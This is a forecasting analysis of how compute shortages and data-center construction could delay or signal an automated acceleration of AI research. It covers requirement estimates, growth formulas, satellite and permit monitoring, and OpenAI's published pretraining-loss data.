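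Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But some methods help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Past gains of that kind came partly from growing compute, so they would not continue on fixed hardware. Davidson thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs grow only a little in that time. This is a guess about the companies' internal practices, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

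A reader of Davidson's 2025 post objected that the formula gives an absurd result if one slow researcher, Bob, has all of today's chips. With σ at about 0.7, it implies that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress only a few times faster than Bob alone, but today's companies are already much faster than Bob. The ceiling therefore depends on whether labor or compute is scarcer at the start. Compute has been growing much faster than the number of researchers, so labor may now be scarcer, in which case the ceiling would be higher than in the table.

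Davidson cautiously estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software alone raises effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. That is a very demanding threshold. A tenfold speed-up of AI research is considerably more likely and would be enough to alarm most governments.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for such a speed-up. If labor grows tenfold, ten times the compute is enough for ten times the research effort, because the result is equivalent to ten copies of today's laboratory. With unlimited AI labor, less compute may be enough. The laboratory would need a third of today's research compute at σ = 0.83, 1.8 times today's amount at 0.71, and five times at 0.5. It would need the full ten times only if labor could not replace compute at all.

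This estimate covers only the compute needed to reach a given level of research effort. Ten laboratories would duplicate some of each other's work, and sustaining the pace would take more compute as ideas get harder to find. But even on the skeptics' assumptions, the first tenfold speed-up would not take a thousand times as much compute.

### Better chips and more chips

If better software cannot sustain an acceleration by itself, better chips or more of them might. Forethought gives rough odds that each of the three feedback loops it describes would speed up progress if AI did all the work involved.

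| What AI improves | Hardware needed | Chance of acceleration | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | none | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | new chips from existing factories | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

Forethought supports the second row with historical evidence that each time the world doubled its total effort in chip research, the amount of computation a dollar could buy doubled about five times. The third row rests on the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots and factories, if raw materials do not run short. The odds rise to 75% when the software and chip technology loops work together, and to 90% when all three do. Forethought left regulation and war out of these estimates, which it calls very rough.

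The loops that need the most hardware are the most likely to keep accelerating, but also the slowest to start. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, a software-driven acceleration improves effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, and the chip loops take over later. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* reports that the effective compute used in training has recently risen about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gain would be about three years of progress in one burst. Outsiders who relied on new chip factories as their warning sign would miss that burst.

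Compute might also not be the main constraint. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practice, and that laboratories lack the data for it to practice most things people do. The internet is full of code but has no comparable record of how people run companies or win negotiations. In Reed's view, simulations don't solve this, because AI researchers in a sealed data center could not tell whether their models were really improving. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass an automatic grader on one well-known test. Reed concludes that AI would have to work throughout the economy before it could become superhuman at most jobs.

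This is a better argument against sudden superintelligence in every field than against an acceleration of AI research. Much AI research consists of writing code and running tests on a computer, which gives AI plenty of practice. If Reed is right about the rest of the economy, broad superintelligence would require at least enough compute to serve a large part of it, which is far more than one laboratory has. Companies are already building data centers to serve customers across the economy.

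### From chips to AI researchers

The number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on how much text the chips can produce and how much text a day's research takes:

AI researchers = H100e × tokens per H100e per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. They base the number of tokens each AI researcher would use per day on a test in which AI systems worked on research problems for up to eight hours and produced 500,000 tokens on average. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives about 20 million researchers. They allow for a factor of ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

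At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute, or 850,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), for inference. Each H100e generated about 12 million tokens per day, enough to run 24 AI researchers. That estimate is probably too high for long research projects, because the long requests typical of agents can cut a chip's output 40-fold.

| Assumption | AI researchers per H100e | H100e for a million AI researchers |
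|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens per researcher-day | 24 | 42,000 |
| 5 million tokens per researcher-day | 2.4 | 420,000 |
| 500,000 tokens, output 40 times lower | 0.6 | 1.7 million |
| 5 million tokens, output 40 times lower | 0.06 | 17 million |

The largest laboratories have enough computing power at the end of 2026 for the first three rows, but not for the last. The requirement could be even higher if the first expert-level systems think very slowly. Forethought considers a case in which an AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But the computation needed would fall quickly as the software improved.

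An argument that has circulated since 2022 leads to a similar number. It is based on the fact that training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. That is roughly a million tokens a day per copy, or two researcher-days by Chan and colleagues' measure. The copies would therefore do the work of several hundred thousand researchers or more, and Forethought expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

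Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data, and running it takes about two per weight for each token it processes. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can therefore process about 45 trillion tokens with the same amount of computation. If each AI researcher processes 500,000 tokens a day, that is 90 million days of work. If training took three months, the same chips could run a million AI researchers for the next three months. In practice, memory speed would keep the number lower.

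Running the AI researchers is thus unlikely to be the main obstacle, but each would have little compute for experiments. If OpenAI's 20 million AI researchers shared the other half of its end-2025 compute, each would get one H100 for about an hour a day. A few thousand human researchers sharing the same compute would each have hundreds of chips full-time. A sensible laboratory would run fewer AI researchers and let them think longer about which experiments to run.

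### Why the requirement falls

Any estimate of the compute needed for a given task soon goes out of date. Chan and colleagues cite *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, for the estimate that training efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, or rises roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 600,000 H100e to train in December 2026 would take about 100,000 a year later and 17,000 a year after that. An older estimate for language models, a doubling every eight months, gives an eightfold gain over two years instead of 36-fold.

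The price of running a model at a given level of performance has also dropped 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better chips. Chan and colleagues conclude that after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency improvement would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years.

Recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that training already takes less compute than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) focuses on this figure. Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities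 and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

An H100 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, if it reaches 40% of its peak speed in the usual 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, 32,000 H100s could train a model with 10^26 operations in about three months. Colossus 1 has more than nine times as many H100e, and Anthropic was on course to have nearly 5 million by the end of 2026. If the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same 32,000 chips could then run it as up to a million AI researchers. That is 31 researchers per H100e, close to the estimate of 24 above, though both figures assume the same number of tokens per researcher-day.

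According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training. But it does not include the experiments that led up to each model. "Most" also allows for exceptions, and a reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

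The figure also matters for the bottleneck argument. If Anthropic gave half of its nearly 5 million H100e to research, it could run more than 80 experiments a day, each using 1% of the compute of a 10^26-operation training run, but fewer than one a day at the full size. A laboratory therefore has far more room for research than the phrase "near-frontier experiment" suggests, provided the smaller experiments are good enough.

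If training takes less computing power, an acceleration may also reach its limit sooner. Forethought estimated that software could improve a trillionfold, assuming that the first AI to match top human experts would take 10^29 operations to train, 100,000 times as many as a human brain uses in learning. If 10^26 or 10^27 is enough, some of that improvement has already happened, and only a billionfold or ten-billionfold improvement remains, which is still enough for an enormous acceleration.

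Better efficiency reduces the compute needed to train a model of given ability and to run AI researchers. But as Chan and colleagues point out, it may not reduce the compute needed for experiments. If laboratories use every gain to train more capable models, and experiments have to grow with them, the number of useful experiments per chip stays the same. Dividing the whole requirement by six every year would then underestimate it.

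### Three requirements

The estimates can be reduced to three cases for a laboratory with 5 to 7 million H100e, about what Anthropic and OpenAI were each on course to have at the end of 2026.

| Requirement | H100e | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Within today's stock | up to 5 to 7 million | Small experiments are informative enough, or AI labor can largely replace them |
| About ten times today's stock | 50 to 70 million | Research speeds up only as fast as compute for experiments grows |
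| Far beyond today's stock | 500 million or more | Software gains run out early, and progress depends on new chips and factories |

The first case needs the most attention from anyone planning for a short warning. A tenfold speed-up is possible on existing compute even if σ is only 0.83, but it requires AI that can do nearly all research tasks, which companies do not yet have, and enough useful ideas that can be tested with little compute.

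The second figure is close to the skeptics' worst case for a tenfold speed-up. It exceeds the roughly 39 million H100e running worldwide at the end of 2026, so a single company could not reach it by outbidding everyone else. The third, 500 million, is about a hundred times what one laboratory has and is not based on a published estimate. It represents an acceleration that cannot happen until the chip industry grows.

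Better software will reduce the three requirements by different amounts. The first could fall about sixfold in a year, because most of that computing power would go to running AI researchers and small experiments. The second may hardly fall if experiments have to grow with the largest models.

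## Calculating the warning time that is left

Three numbers are enough to roughly estimate how long a lack of hardware could delay an acceleration: the compute a developer has running, the larger amount an acceleration would need, and the rate at which the developer's compute grows. The amount needed matters most, and researchers know the least about it.

### The formula

If a stock of chips grows by the same factor every year, the time it takes to reach the requirement is:

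T = ln(R ÷ S) ÷ ln(g)

T is the time in years. R is the compute that an acceleration requires, and S is the compute the developer has running at the start, both in H100e. The growth factor g is how many times larger the stock becomes in a year, and ln is the natural logarithm. If S is already as large as R, T is zero.

After T years the stock is S × g^T. Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms gives the formula. For example, a stock that is one-sixteenth of the requirement and quadruples every year reaches it in two years, since 4 × 4 = 16. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes the same growth rate, with installed compute doubling every six months.

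T equals the delay only if the AI is good enough on the day the count starts. If the AI needs another year, the stock keeps growing during that year, so the delay is a year shorter, or zero if T is a year or less. T is therefore the longest delay that a hardware shortage could still cause, as long as the stock grows as assumed and the requirement does not rise.

### One developer that needs 10 million H100e

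Suppose an acceleration requires 10 million H100e, and the developer's stock of compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. The stocks below for 2023 to 2025 are Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI. The last is a projection, four times the 2025 figure.

| End of year | Stock (million H100e) | Requirement ÷ stock | Years until 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.1 | 100 | 3.3 |
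| 2024 | 0.39 | 26 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| 2026 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Every row gives the same date, around April 2027. Each year of building shortened the wait by a year, and nothing happened that an outsider would have recognized as the loss of warning.

The projection for 2026 is probably about right, but may be somewhat high. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 GW at the end of the year. If the new capacity is as dense as Abilene, at 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, OpenAI would have between 5.5 and 6.7 million H100e. Spending trends suggest slightly faster growth, of about 4.5-fold a year, because OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year and, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If OpenAI has only 5.5 million H100e, the wait is five months instead of three.

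Errors of this size have little effect on the wait. If the stock grows fourfold a year, starting with half the estimated amount adds six months. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 gives a wait of 1.1 to 1.5 years. But estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and each factor of ten changes the wait by 1.7 years.

The formula also treats the requirement as a threshold, with no acceleration until a laboratory has the full 10 million. *Agreements Have a Clock* instead assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. On that assumption, a laboratory with 6.8 million would already do research at 82% of the full pace, and one with 1.7 million at 41%, if each gave research the same share of its chips as a laboratory with 10 million. A hardware shortfall would then slow an acceleration more than delay it,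 and T would overstate the protection.

### A gap that construction already covers

At the end of 2026, the developer in the example is 3.2 million H100e short. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build, so construction of one that opens in April 2027 would typically have started early in 2025. The developer therefore made the decisions that close this gap well before the end of 2026.

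This remains true even if growth falls well short of fourfold. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a single campus, already under construction, will hold 5.1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2028. That is more than the gap, but it would come more than a year and a half later than in the example.

Anthropic would be in a similar position. With nearly 5 million H100e at the end of 2026 and fourfold annual growth, it would need slightly more than half a year to reach 10 million. The five data centers that lenders have financed for it will have 1.43 GW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. At the density of recent sites, that is enough for perhaps 1.7 to 3.1 million H100e. Most of the rest would have to come from Amazon and Google, with which Anthropic signed further multi-gigawatt expansions in April 2026.

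Someone who began watching for warning signs in December 2026 would therefore see no unusual permit application or land purchase before the 10 million were running.

### A requirement of 100 million

If an acceleration needs 100 million H100e, the same developer reaches that number in 1.9 years, around the end of 2028, if its compute grows fourfold a year. The formula does not account for whether that many chips will exist. About 39 million H100e are running worldwide at the end of 2026. If that total grows 2.6-fold a year, it passes 100 million at the end of 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, also predicted a world total of 100 million for December 2027.

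By the end of 2028, the world would have about 250 million. One developer with 100 million would hold 40% of the total, up from 17% two years earlier, and would need to get about half of the compute installed in the final year. If Anthropic also kept quadrupling, the two companies would hold nearly 70%.

The leading laboratories can sustain fourfold annual growth only for a short time, by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that once they can take no more share from other users, quadrupling every year would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. With spending at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, that growth seems possible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

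A developer whose share of the world's compute stays constant reaches 100 million in 2.8 years. AI 2027 forecast that each of the two or three largest developers would have 15 to 20% of the world total by late 2027. With a share in that range, a developer reaches 100 million in 2.7 to 3 years, in the second half of 2029.

These figures assume that chip output keeps growing at its recent pace, which depends on factories that companies are still expanding or building. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made the equivalent of only 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024. A developer that needed more chips than the industry already plans to produce would have to wait two to five years for upgraded or new factories.

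### When the requirement falls

All these waits assume a fixed requirement. If better software reduces it every year, the stock and the requirement move toward each other, and the formula becomes:

T = ln(R ÷ S) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(f))

Here f is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. If an acceleration needs a thousand times as much compute as exists, and hardware grows 2.6-fold a year, the gap takes 7.2 years to close with a fixed requirement. If the requirement also falls sixfold a year, which is the recent rate for the compute needed to train a model of given ability, the gap closes in 2.5 years. In that time hardware grows 11-fold and the requirement shrinks 90-fold, so software improvements close most of the gap.

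If the compute requirement falls over time, the developer with 6.8 million H100e growing fourfold a year will meet it sooner. The wait shortens from over three months to six weeks for a requirement that starts at 10 million H100e, and from 1.9 years to ten months for one that starts at 100 million.

Sixfold is close to the value that would leave the least warning, because it applies the saving in training to the entire requirement. The skeptics' argument about experiments implies a value below 1. Epoch AI estimates that compute for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs and nothing offsets that growth, the requirement rises fivefold a year while the developer's stock rises only fourfold. The gap then widens by a quarter each year and never closes.

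Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict because of this uncertainty. The modest size of most of Anthropic's training runs in 2026 is some evidence against such a steep rise, at least at that company. A planner probably has to consider everything from a requirement that falls quickly to one that hardly falls at all.

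### Building early compared with cheaper AI

Companies building ahead of need and AI needing less compute both shorten the delay. A hypothetical developer that builds just in time helps separate the two effects. It keeps the 0.1 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2023 until its AI is good enough for an acceleration, which this example assumes happens at the end of 2026. Its stock then grows fourfold a year. The table shows the delay in years if an acceleration needs 10 million H100e at the end of 2026.

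| When the developer builds | Requirement stays the same | Requirement falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only once its AI is good enough | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Continuously since 2023 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the requirement stays constant, front-loading shortens the delay by three years. Without front-loading, a falling requirement shortens it by 1.9 years. Together they shorten it by 3.2 years, much less than the sum, because front-loading already removes most of the waiting that a falling requirement would remove, leaving it to take off only another two months.

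At 100 million H100-equivalents, the falling hardware requirement for AI matters more. Front-loading the buildout again shortens the delay by about three years, from 5.0 to 1.9, and the falling requirement then shortens it by another 1.1 years.

The comparison understates the effect of software progress in one respect, because it counts only reductions in the requirement after 2026. If the requirement is 10 million with the software of late 2026 and had been falling sixfold a year, it was 60 million with the software of a year earlier. At fourfold annual growth, construction would take 1.3 years to close that gap. Each year of software progress at the sixfold rate therefore shortens the wait by 1.3 years, while each year of construction shortens it by one.

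The 3.3-year figure also understates the effect of front-loading. If every company had waited, nobody would have had a reason to expand the chip factories. Producing 10 million H100e at TSMC's 2024 rate would take between five and ten years. The just-in-time developer would probably have to wait for new factories, so its delay would be closer to four or five years. It also might not have had AI good enough for an acceleration in 2026, since it would have had so little compute for developing it.

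### A model with slower hardware

A model from September 2026 gives a more comforting result for some cases, largely because hardware grows slowly in the model. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) examines when AI's contribution to AI research becomes self-amplifying. This depends on a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares how strongly each improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next.

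In the part of the model that deals with physical limits, more hardware does not change this number, but it does determine which AI systems the world can run. Burtsev defines *physical headroom* as the available compute divided by the compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), at the moment when software alone would reach it. AGI here means broad competence across a set of tasks. A headroom of 8 means there is eight times as much compute as AGI needs, which is a hardware overhang. If headroom is 0.75, AGI has to wait for a third more hardware.

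The compute needed then rises 100-fold between AGI and superintelligence, while the hardware grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.25 a year, which is 28% a year or a doubling every 2.8 years. In Burtsev's software scenario, superintelligence would follow AGI after 11.8 years if hardware were unlimited. The hardware grows only 19-fold in that time, so a headroom of 2 is not enough. The table compares Burtsev's assumed hardware growth with the 2.6-fold growth of the past year, leaving everything else the same.

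| Physical headroom | Extra wait for superintelligence, hardware growing 28% a year | The same, hardware growing 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none |
| 2 | 3.8 years | none |
| 0.75 | 7.7 years | none |

At 0.75, AGI itself arrives 1.2 years late with slow hardware and less than four months late with fast hardware. So at recent growth rates, the physical limit adds little delay in this scenario.

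In Burtsev's fastest software scenario, superintelligence would follow AGI in less than half a year if hardware were unlimited. Construction could not plausibly provide 100 times the compute that quickly, so hardware does delay superintelligence, even with a headroom of 8. It then arrives about ten years after AGI with the slow growth, or 2.6 years after AGI with 2.6-fold growth. Hardware would cause no delay if the world had 65 times as much compute as AGI needs.

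Burtsev presents these values as illustrations, and slow growth is more defensible for the period in which the model uses it. In the slower scenario, AGI arrives almost 13 years after 2026, when today's construction boom may be long over. The long hardware delays from that scenario would be misleading if applied to an acceleration in 2027 or 2028. The 100-fold rise, which Burtsev treats as net of algorithmic progress, is also not based on measurement. If the true net rise were tenfold, a headroom of 8 would leave almost no hardware delay.

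### Delay and notice for three requirements

The next table assumes a developer that has 6.8 million H100e at the end of 2026 and whose AI is good enough for an acceleration on that day. The three requirements from the previous section are the developer's whole stock, ten times that stock, and 500 million H100e. Delays are in years.

| Requirement (million H100e) | Stock grows fourfold | Stock grows 2.6-fold | Stock grows 2.6-fold, requirement falls sixfold | Notice left from construction |
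|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None, since the chips are running |
| 68 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 | Up to the length of the delay, but little if the requirement falls |
| 500 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 1.6 | Up to the length of the delay, mainly from new chip factories |

If the developer needed 68 million, finishing all seven of OpenAI's American Stargate sites would bring the stock to only about 26 million. The developer would have to order the other 42 million, and outsiders could notice those orders. But if the requirement falls sixfold a year, it drops to 11 million after twelve months, and the developer can meet it from sites already under construction.

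The fourfold column's figure for 500 million is hard to believe, because the developer would then own about two-thirds of the world's compute. At 2.6-fold growth, the wait lasts until mid-2031, about when a leading-edge factory approved in December 2026 would be producing chips.

If the AI becomes good enough only at the end of 2028, the two extra years of construction reduce the delays in the first two columns by two years. The delay is then between zero and five months for 68 million and between 1.1 and 2.5 years for 500 million.

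### Common errors

Counting announced capacity as if it were running is an easy mistake to make. Adding the New Mexico campus to the developer's 6.8 million gives 11.9 million, which seems to meet the 10 million requirement two years before the campus is due to be finished. In November 2026, the New Carlisle campus had slightly more than half of the 1,925 MW of IT power that Epoch AI (2026) lists as planned. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that a February satellite image of Lordstown showed some cleared land and no large-scale data center construction.

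Contracts for electricity are even further from running chips. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's Project Camellia in Georgia plans to contract 3.2 GW from the local utility for delivery in stages between 2028 and 2032. The utility may cut the supply by up to 1 GW when demand is high. But leaving out all such projects is also a mistake, because closing a gap would then seem to require new decisions.

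Confusing IT power with facility power usually causes a smaller error. At Epoch AI's 99 sites, facility power is 30% higher than IT power. Treating it as IT power would overestimate the compute by 30% and shorten the calculated wait by about two months at fourfold growth. Companies often don't say which they mean. Epoch AI is about 90% sure that OpenAI's figure of 1.9 GW for the end of 2025 refers to IT power. If it refers to facility power, OpenAI had just over a million H100e, and the wait for 10 million was 1.6 years instead of 1.3.

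Two other measures of power can mislead in the same way. According to Epoch AI, a data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. Average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity, so an estimate based on electricity use will be too low unless it corrects for this.

Calculating a single developer's wait from the world total can miss a delay completely. The example requires 10 million H100e, and the world has 39 million, but the developer has only 6.8 million of them. For a requirement of 68 million, the calculated wait is seven months using the world total and 1.7 to 2.4 years using the developer's own stock. The world total is the right starting point only if a government or a group of companies could pool nearly all the chips.

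## Reading construction as a signal, and what else to watch

New data-center construction currently reveals little about whether an acceleration in AI progress is coming, because companies are building as fast as they can either way.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write A for "an acceleration will begin within two years" and S for "construction surges". The probability of A once someone has seen S is:

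P(A given S) = P(S given A) × P(A) ÷ [P(S given A) × P(A) + P(S given not A) × P(not A)]

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that an acceleration is approaching. In 1,000 possible worlds, one would be approaching in 100. If construction surges in 80% of those worlds (80) and in 10% of the other 900 (90), then 170 worlds have a surge. An acceleration is approaching in 80 of those 170, so seeing a surge raises the planner's estimate from 10% to 47%.

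Now suppose that companies build heavily to serve their customers in almost every world. Construction surges in 95% of the worlds with an approaching acceleration and in 90% of the others. There are then 95 + 810 = 905 worlds with a surge, so the estimate rises only to 95/905, or 10.5%.

| Invented case | Surge if an acceleration is approaching | Surge if not | Estimate after a surge | Estimate after no surge |
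|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surges are rare | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Surges are routine | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |

The result depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 8 in the upper row and about 1.06 in the lower. Nearly 40 independent observations with the weaker ratio would be needed to move the estimate as far as one with the stronger. The next 40 campuses would not move it that far, because the same customer demand explains all of them and they are therefore not independent observations.

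In the lower row, a planner would learn more if building stopped, since that would cut the estimate roughly in half. Anyone who raised their estimate in 2024, when the buildout was surprising, has no reason to raise it again for each new site, because that would count the same news twice.

### The view that the buildout is the warning

One could object that all this sets the wrong test, because the buildout is itself the warning and outsiders received it years early and in public. Epoch AI (2026), reviewing its own work in 2025, makes the milder claim that tracking large data centers gives "early, concrete signals" of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing.

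There are good reasons to treat construction as a warning sign. By Epoch AI's calculation, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. The companies are also open about what some of the chips are for. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, write that the leading AI companies aim to automate AI research and development. Together, the construction and the stated aim have already given outsiders notice. Early notice is also the most useful kind for a legislature, which may need years to pass a law and set up an agency.

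Construction records can show roughly when a developer will have enough compute for an acceleration, but not when the acceleration will start. If it needs 10 million H100e, a planner who extrapolated OpenAI's growth at the end of 2024 could have worked out that the chips would be running around April 2027. The same records would not have shown whether AI able to do the research would arrive in 2026, in 2029 or much later. They also don't show when a company moves its chips from serving customers to research.

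So the buildout is a good reason to prepare now. A government that wants a trigger for emergency measures has to find one elsewhere.

### What satellites and permits reveal

Outsiders can follow the construction closely. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, the news and other databases, then looks for them in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. When Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the location by comparing the buildings with Amazon's in Indiana.

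Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days and are sharp enough to date land clearing. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better. Permits provide some of the information that satellite images don't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a site normally needs an air quality permit, and the application may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

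The power estimates are accurate enough for this purpose. Most are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, while estimates of the compute an acceleration needs differ by a factor of a hundred. At Abilene, six sources put facility power at 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Its first estimates can be badly wrong, though. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

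Epoch AI assumes that a building will start running 150 days after its roof is finished, which leaves time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. A new roof therefore gives outsiders about five months' notice of new compute. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones the predicted date until it sees that equipment. The 150-day rule alone would have predicted that the first five of Meta's tents in Ohio would be running by June 2026, but they were still waiting for power at the end of August.

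Two gaps matter more than these errors. The database covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute, so much expansion could happen at sites it does not track. Epoch AI also often does not know who uses a data center, because cloud companies and AI developers keep many of their arrangements secret. Even a perfect count of the cooling fans would show only how much heat the chips give off, which is much the same whether they serve customers or run automated researchers.

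### Construction that would still be news

A construction project is informative if ordinary business would rarely produce it. An order far above the trend could qualify, but the trend is already steep, with the record for IT power at one site doubling every ten months. Colossus 2 grew by almost a third between June and late November 2026, which was less than the roughly 40% expected from the trend.

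Suppose instead that a developer orders twice as much compute as its own trend implies. If that happens in 40% of worlds with an approaching acceleration and in 10% of others (again, invented numbers), the estimate rises from 10% to 31%. The signal would be useful, but a surge can have other causes. Developers in Texas, for example, may have hurried to get permits before a governor who had promised to pause them took office, and that rush would look much the same in the data.

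The earliest physical signal is the expansion of chip factories, since a leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build. Commercial demand usually explains these expansions too. SK Hynix brought its Yongin factories forward by twelve years because it expects AI companies to keep buying memory. An expansion would be a stronger warning sign if no forecast of customer demand could justify it, or if a government paid for it and gave no commercial reason.

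Factory output is also easy to misread when it covers only one component. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to have access to one-eleventh as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia in 2028, up from one seventy-third in 2026. Over the same two years, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory is due to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. Someone who watched only Chinese memory plants would therefore overestimate how fast Huawei was catching up.

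Construction is most informative about a state or company that starts with little compute. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test case. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it has 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100 equivalents. That was 7% of the compute at Colossus 2 when Epoch AI compared them in early November 2026, and Colossus 2 has grown since. A site like Horinger would hardly attract attention in the United States.

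The campus's known plans do not suggest a sprint. Epoch AI projects that it will have 141,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2028, an increase of about three-quarters. The record for a single site would grow more than fourfold in that time if it kept doubling every seven months. One unconfirmed report suggests that the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings. Satellite images of crews clearing land for dozens of buildings at once would be important new evidence. Huawei is short of chips, so an observer would have to ask where it expected to get enough to fill them.

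A large import of chips would be just as visible, because installing them would require a great deal of construction. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and uses about as much power, so three million of them would have 37 times Horinger's compute and need over 4 GW of IT power, about 25 times what Horinger has.

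Even then, an outsider could not be sure of the purpose. The Council on Foreign Relations also expects China's chip shortage to get worse because demand there is growing so quickly, so Chinese companies would have plenty of ordinary uses for the chips. Outsiders also see less in China because substations there are often inside buildings and Epoch AI's database is still mostly American.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

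Since construction provides so little information about the timing of a takeoff, a planner needs measures of the AI itself. OpenAI published an unusually direct measure on November 22, 2026.

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results.

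loss = average of −ln(p)

This quantity is also called log-perplexity. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that accompanied the data, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI developers should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to figures collected in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The typical probability given to the correct token rises from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at a loss of 0.76 and about 50% between 0.70 and 0.68.

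METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, analyzed the data two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to OpenAI's next range would take around three years at the earlier pace and five or six months at the recent one.

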